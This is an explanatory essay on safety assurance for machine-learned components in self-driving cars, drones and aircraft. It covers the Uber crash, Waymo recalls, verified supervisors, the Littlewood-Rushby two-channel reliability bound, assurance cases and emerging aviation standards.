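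The car also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber disabled during automated driving because its radar could have interfered with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With the system active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, and it would not have suppressed braking as Uber's software did. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but it is still good evidence that a separate safeguard would have helped.

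### A rule for unstable labels

A rule that responded to repeated changes of label could have saved the woman only if it had also acted in time. A cautious rule might have made the car plan for the worst of all the paths predicted under the recent labels. This would not have helped until 1.5 seconds before impact, because every earlier prediction placed her outside the car's path.

A rule could instead brake the car whenever an object ahead changes label three times within two seconds. It would have triggered no later than 2.7 seconds before impact, with about 50 metres left. The car needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 m/s within Uber's original braking limits, so it would have stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

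Harmless objects might trigger the same alarm too often. If a car tracks 500 objects near its path in an hour and 1% of them change label that often, it will brake hard five times an hour for no reason, which is dangerous in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the investigators do not attribute these collisions to false alarms. Uber said it suppressed braking because it feared such alarms.

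A milder response, such as slowing at 2 m/s², would only have delayed the passengers slightly if the alarm had been false. If the car had begun slowing at that rate 2.7 seconds before impact, it would have been travelling at about 17 m/s when the software recognised the emergency. With immediate full braking, it could then have stopped in about 21 metres, just within the 22 metres available.

Uber instead changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and to stop suppressing emergency braking, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Keeping the positions seems the better first step, because an unstable label then matters only if the object is also moving towards the car's path. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software and reported that it would have labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking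 more than 4 seconds before. The new version also contained other changes, so the test does not show how much keeping the positions contributed.

Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it tested at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software can therefore delay the braking decision until an object is much closer and probably easier to identify.

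### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver. A learned model proposes a path, and the layer that checks the path is also at least partly learned. Waymo's recall reports to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describe what the cars did and sometimes why.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had caused no such problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The change sometimes made the feature treat a stopped car as blocking the bus and move it. The report does not state whether the prediction method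 was learned.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, after what the report calls successful validation. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* relays the agency's statement that most of the reported incidents came after the correction was complete. This is worrying, but it does not by itself show that the correction failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, and the period afterward lasted almost twelve months, so more incidents could have occurred in that period even if the rate per mile fell.

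According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers a different recall, a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Because the car had already detected the hazard, better detection alone would not correct this. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

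NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six Waymo cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. It attributes the May events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The correction improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

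Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

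On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered 4,488 cars, and the freeway problem still had no lasting fix, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

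Neither the school-bus report nor the spring construction-zone report mentions the layer that checks proposed paths. That layer may have approved the manoeuvres, raised an alarm that something else overrode, or had no rule that applied. Engineers outside the company cannot tell which of these happened, so they can use the incidents as evidence about the whole car but not about the checking layer.

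Rivers also cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This claim is compatible with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn entries into closed lanes, so they don't count as crashes, even though a worker could have been standing behind the cones. The crash figure also combines different kinds of driving. Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the overall rate could be low even if the rate in freeway construction zones is much higher.

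### Events that never reach the record

Driving on public roads revealed combinations that would be hard to list in advance, such as a courtesy towards buses that made cars pass them illegally. But records of failures are usually incomplete. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the school-bus behaviour, but the first event it identified had not led to a citation and was found by its own monitoring. A car's entry into a closed lane goes uncounted if neither the company nor a witness notices it.

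The records often omit the number of successes too. Eleven entries into closed lanes in a hundred encounters with closures would imply a very different failure rate from eleven in a hundred thousand. The events are also not independent. The 13 spring entries fell on only three dates, probably because cars with the same software met the same or similar closures.

A long record without accidents can also mislead if people were ready to intervene. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the runs had been independent and had all used the same software, they would have supported 95% confidence in a fatal-crash rate below one in about 17,000 runs. But the cars had operators, some of whom told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Whenever an operator braked for one, the run didn't show what the software would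 have done.

Waymo faces a similar difficulty in California, where its driverless cars are barred from freeways until the company shows that its corrective action works. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, it would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Until then, those encounters have to come from simulations, closed tracks or drives with a person at the wheel. That person cannot be expected to let the car continue towards a road crew to see whether it stops.

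## What can be claimed for a verified supervisor and an unverified component together

Auto GCAS works without learned perception, but a self-driving car's supervisor usually needs it. This difference largely determines whether engineers can extend a proof about the supervisor to the whole machine.

### Supervisors with and without learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two models that such a supervisor uses. The local model records what is currently around the machine, such as the road layout and the positions of pedestrians. The domain model describes how those things behave, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. The supervisor uses the domain model to predict what a proposed action would do to the objects in the local model. Engineers can write a domain model by hand and verify the code that applies it, so the local model is usually the weak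 point.

A system is "assuredly guarded" if its supervisor uses no machine learning for perception or action, and engineers can assure the supervisor by conventional methods. One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, called a geofence. Ordinary navigation supplies the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A learned planner can propose any route, because the supervisor's check doesn't depend on the planner.

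A self-driving car with a verified collision check is "unassuredly guarded" if the check gets pedestrians' positions from learned vision. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, that person is absent from the car's local model, and the check can pass a plan that would hit them. The proof covers only the check's comparison of plans with that model. To conclude that the car will not hit anyone, an engineer must also assume that the vision system finds everyone. The check still catches bad plans, such as steering towards a pedestrian the vision system has found.

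Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs along these lines:

| Design | Assurance for the whole system |
|---|---|
| Verified check that uses the primary system's learned perception | None, because perception errors pass through |
| Verified check on a local model built by two different perception systems | Weak, because both may miss the same object |
| Backup with no learned parts | Strong, for the hazards the backup covers |
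| The same backup, plus a learned safety layer | Strong for the same hazards, with fewer harsh interventions |

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the machine's job. A shuttle bus on an isolated track, for example, doesn't need learned perception to avoid other traffic. On public roads, the obvious backup is automatic emergency braking with conventional sensing, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

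### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Engineers can quantify the reliability of a verified supervisor and an unverified component together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from a problem at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults. A regulator might accept that it probably had none, but not that it certainly had none.

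Let *p* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *q* be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect simple channel never fails. For an imperfect one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does. Therefore

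P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = *p* × *q*

Multiplying *p* by *q* is valid because whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on the current demand. If *p* and *q* are known, learning that the simple channel contains a fault doesn't change the chance that the complex channel fails on that demand. With *p* = 10⁻³ and *q* = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

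The 1% is the degree of doubt that one supervisor is perfect, not a failure rate. Out of 100 comparable projects, 99 would have a perfect supervisor, while the other project's supervisor might fail on one demand in 1,000. The figure of 10⁻⁵ is the average probability of failure per demand over all 100, and an operator cannot know which kind it has bought.

Littlewood and Rushby had conventional software in mind for the complex channel, but the derivation uses only the channel's failure rate. A learned component can replace that software if engineers can estimate *p* for the conditions of use. If fog raised *p* from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹, the bound would rise to 10⁻³, even though the supervisor had not changed.

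### What "perfect" has to cover

A perfect channel never violates its critical safety properties, however long it runs. Perfection requires more than a valid proof, because a proof shows only that the channel meets its specification, which may be wrong. Perfection also covers the channel's whole design, not just its software. Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware breakdowns, which engineers can analyse separately. If assessors find a single fault, they must reject the claim of perfection and have the channel replaced.

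They consider values of *q* between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible after thorough verification, and chose 10⁻² for their example because nobody had experience estimating such a probability. The value of *q* is an informed judgement, and no experiment on a single supervisor could measure it.

A supervisor that relies on a fallible classifier does not lower the bound. If the drone's classifier misses one person in 10,000, a supervisor using its labels would certainly fail on some demands, so *q* = 1 and the bound is *p* × 1 = *p*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later studied a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, but they too restrict the product bound to special cases in which one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect.

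### When both estimates are wrong together

Assessors don't know *p* and *q* exactly, and the same mistake could make both estimates too low. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If the developers understood them well, *p* = 0.0002 and *q* = 0.002, and if they understood them badly, *p* = 0.0018 and *q* = 0.018. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the two products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, 64% higher than the product of the averages.

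Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a possible fault common to both channels, such as a misread requirement or a shared sensor. They give that possibility its own probability, *C*, and treat the remaining doubts as independent. The bound becomes approximately

*C* + *pq*

UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common faults. With that value, the total in the example is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better components would not help much, because even if *p* and *q* were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸ and the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

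A flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how a common fault can defeat a monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one rated healthier took charge, but it could not transmit its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The pumping and the warning both failed because they relied on the same mistaken test of whether a computer was healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would probably have raised an alarm much earlier.

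### Unwanted interventions

The designers of the A340 probably suppressed the low-fuel alarm to avoid false alarms. They had some reason to, since an unnecessary intervention can itself be dangerous. In May 1997, for example, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while.

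That monitor met its specification exactly, but the specification was wrong to use roll rate as evidence of a broken connection. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the match between a monitored property and the real event as a matter of reliability, because the match varies from one occasion to the next. They warn that a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it monitors.

The total risk is the rate of missed failures multiplied by the average harm each causes, plus the rate of unwanted interventions multiplied by the average harm each causes. Suppose the drone's fallback is to open a parachute. If the supervisor does this needlessly on one flight in 1,000, and one parachute landing in 100 injures somebody, unwanted interventions cause 10⁻⁵ injuries per flight. That is as large as the product bound in the example. If the fallback only made the drone hover for a minute, the same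 false alarms would hardly matter.

### Why two learned channels are different

The same multiplication works for two neural networks only if their failures are independent, and some images are harder than others for any network. If each network misses one person in 1,000, both may therefore miss the same person more often than once in a million.

Suppose 1% of images are hard because of glare, and each network fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each then fails on one image in 1,000. Even if their failures on the hard images are independent, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all images, which is 100 times the naive estimate. The general formula is

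P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' chances of failing on a given input. The covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Here it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so it accounts for almost the entire result.

The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from conventional software. Littlewood and Rushby cite careful experiments in which separately developed programs could not be assumed to fail independently. They also cite evidence that two programs were, on average, considerably more reliable than one, and that Airbus aircraft with diverse flight-control software have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure in those systems. But an assessor can't infer from an average benefit how much a particular pair has gained, and testing the pair for independence would take about as long as testing it directly for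 very rare failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect the same difficulty with perception, because some situations are hard to interpret. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise self-driving taxi and was then dragged several yards. Two networks with different designs and training data might both fail here, since neither set of training images is likely to include such an event. There may also be so many kinds of rare event that they remain a substantial share of the risk no matter how many the developers have addressed.

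A second learned system can still be useful if it acts before a conventional backup. Suppose a car's main system identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard. A learned safety layer that treats every object as solid could have changed lanes earlier. If the safety layer fails, the brake still acts, so the safety claim doesn't depend on the two learned systems failing independently.

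### A small assurance case

An assurance case starts from a top claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with further claims or with evidence such as proofs, tests and measurements. Each division needs an argument for why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

Suppose an operator wants to claim that its delivery drone leaves its permitted airspace on at most two flights in 100,000. The drone has a learned planner and a geofence supervisor that uses conventional navigation.

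| Supporting claim | Evidence before use | Data from use |
|---|---|---|
| The planner tries to leave on at most 1 flight in 1,000 | 3,000 representative test flights without an attempt | Number of interventions |
| The probability that the supervisor is imperfect is at most 1% | Proofs of the switching condition and the code, review of the specification, tests of the fallback | Closest approach to the boundary after each intervention |
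| The probability of a fault common to both is at most 10⁻⁵ | Analysis of shared sensors, power and requirements | Disagreements between satellite and inertial position |
| Wind stays below the 12 m/s assumed in the proof | Forecast before take-off | Wind measured in flight |

The top claim follows from these claims by the formula *C* + *pq* = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The tests support *p*, the proofs support *q*, and the wind measurements show whether the proofs apply to the present flight. If any row lost its evidence, the total of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would no longer follow.

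The calculation changes if the top claim is that the drone never lands on a person, because the supervisor then relies on the classifier for its information. When somebody is on the pad, the landing goes wrong if the classifier misses them or the rules are faulty, so the two probabilities add. If the classifier misses a person throughout one landing in 10,000 and the rules have a 1% chance of being faulty, the bound on the probability of failure for such landings is about 1%. Further proof could make the chance of faulty rules negligible, but the bound could not fall below one in 10,000 without a better classifier or a different sensor.

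### Indicators that a claim is weakening

The last column of the table contains possible safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay one metre away from pedestrians. If one car repeatedly comes closer, even without hitting anyone, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does so, the design or the assurance case may be at fault.

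Suppose the drone operator's fleet makes 10,000 flights and the supervisor intervenes on 40 of them. At one attempt per 1,000 flights, there should have been about ten interventions. The new estimate of *p* is 4 × 10⁻³, which raises the bound to 10⁻⁵ + 4 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The top claim no longer follows, although the expected number of escapes in 10,000 flights is still at most 0.5 and there may well have been none. The 40 successful interventions are some evidence that the supervisor works, so the operator may have grounds to lower *q*, but it would be more useful to find out why the planner has changed.

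Indicators help only if somebody acts on them. Commercial aviation requires incidents to be reported and investigated promptly, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect.

### Minimising trust or earning it

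Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to place as little trust as possible in learned components. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Their main objection to the trustworthiness perspective is that better training and more tests do not establish a justified limit on how often the component fails. They add that its supporters often do not realistically assess how much confidence a hazard demands.

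The case for earning trust is that many machines have no good alternative. A conventional backup on a car may react late and harshly, and the main system may have to choose worse manoeuvres to avoid triggering it. The backup also does nothing about hazards other than collisions, such as robotaxis getting in the way of emergency responders, which San Francisco has reported dozens of times. Aviation has similar problems. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that the industry is adopting machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. A backup without learned parts would have to solve the same task.

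Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are necessary and that real systems lie on a spectrum between them. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue against making the learned model the trusted core of a system, but they don't rely on the supervisor alone. In their scheme, engineers use counterexamples from tests to correct their formal models and use test failures to set alarm thresholds. Verified properties become runtime monitors.

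Minimising trust is clearly the better approach for the geofence, because learned perception would add doubt without removing any. For a car among pedestrians, someone has to justify trusting the perception system, and the resulting claim can be only as strong as the test evidence for that system.

*GURU*, a paper from the company that built the system of the same name, describes nuclear, aviation and space authorities as converging on an independent runtime check for every consequential action. But it acknowledges that its sources range from a proposed rule to research papers and do not form a single certification regime.

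### What standards accept in late 2026

The most specific document on supervisors for aircraft is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, from the standards organisation ASTM, which still lists the 2021 version as active. It lets designers use a function that they have not developed to normal aerospace standards, including one based on machine learning, if assured components surround it. These components are an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one fallback, called a recovery function.

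The designer must determine the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the fallback can correct it, and must restrict the system to those conditions. If a drone's monitor works in winds up to 15 m/s and its fallback up to 12 m/s, the limit is 12 m/s. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM recommends defining an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns against using a supervisor to compensate for a poorly designed main function. Designers who do this can update the learned function after approval with less rework.

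Under F3269, the monitor and the fallback may accept only assured data, so neither can take raw labels directly from a neural network. The input manager can turn unassured data into assured data by checking that values are in range and consistent with other measurements. These checks can catch a compass reading of 400 degrees. However, a false "clear" from the drone's classifier is in range, so only an independent measurement of the pad could contradict it. The designer therefore still has to find a way to check whether the output of learned perception is correct.

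Older aviation guidance already allows a strong monitor to raise a system's assurance level. Littlewood and Rushby describe guidelines under which a main channel at level C and a monitor at level A, the most demanding level, can together form a level A system. For autonomous products more generally, Bloomfield and Rushby report that the standard UL 4600 has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, so a manufacturer that follows it must keep testing its claims after release.

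European rules for machine learning in aviation are less advanced. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026, the agency was still moving towards those requirements, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions people cannot understand or track, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A supervisor with readable rules would answer only part of that objection, because the component it supervises would remain opaque.

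The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a document on how to develop and assure aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, along with a separate report on gaps in how the document treats reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that many learned controllers use.
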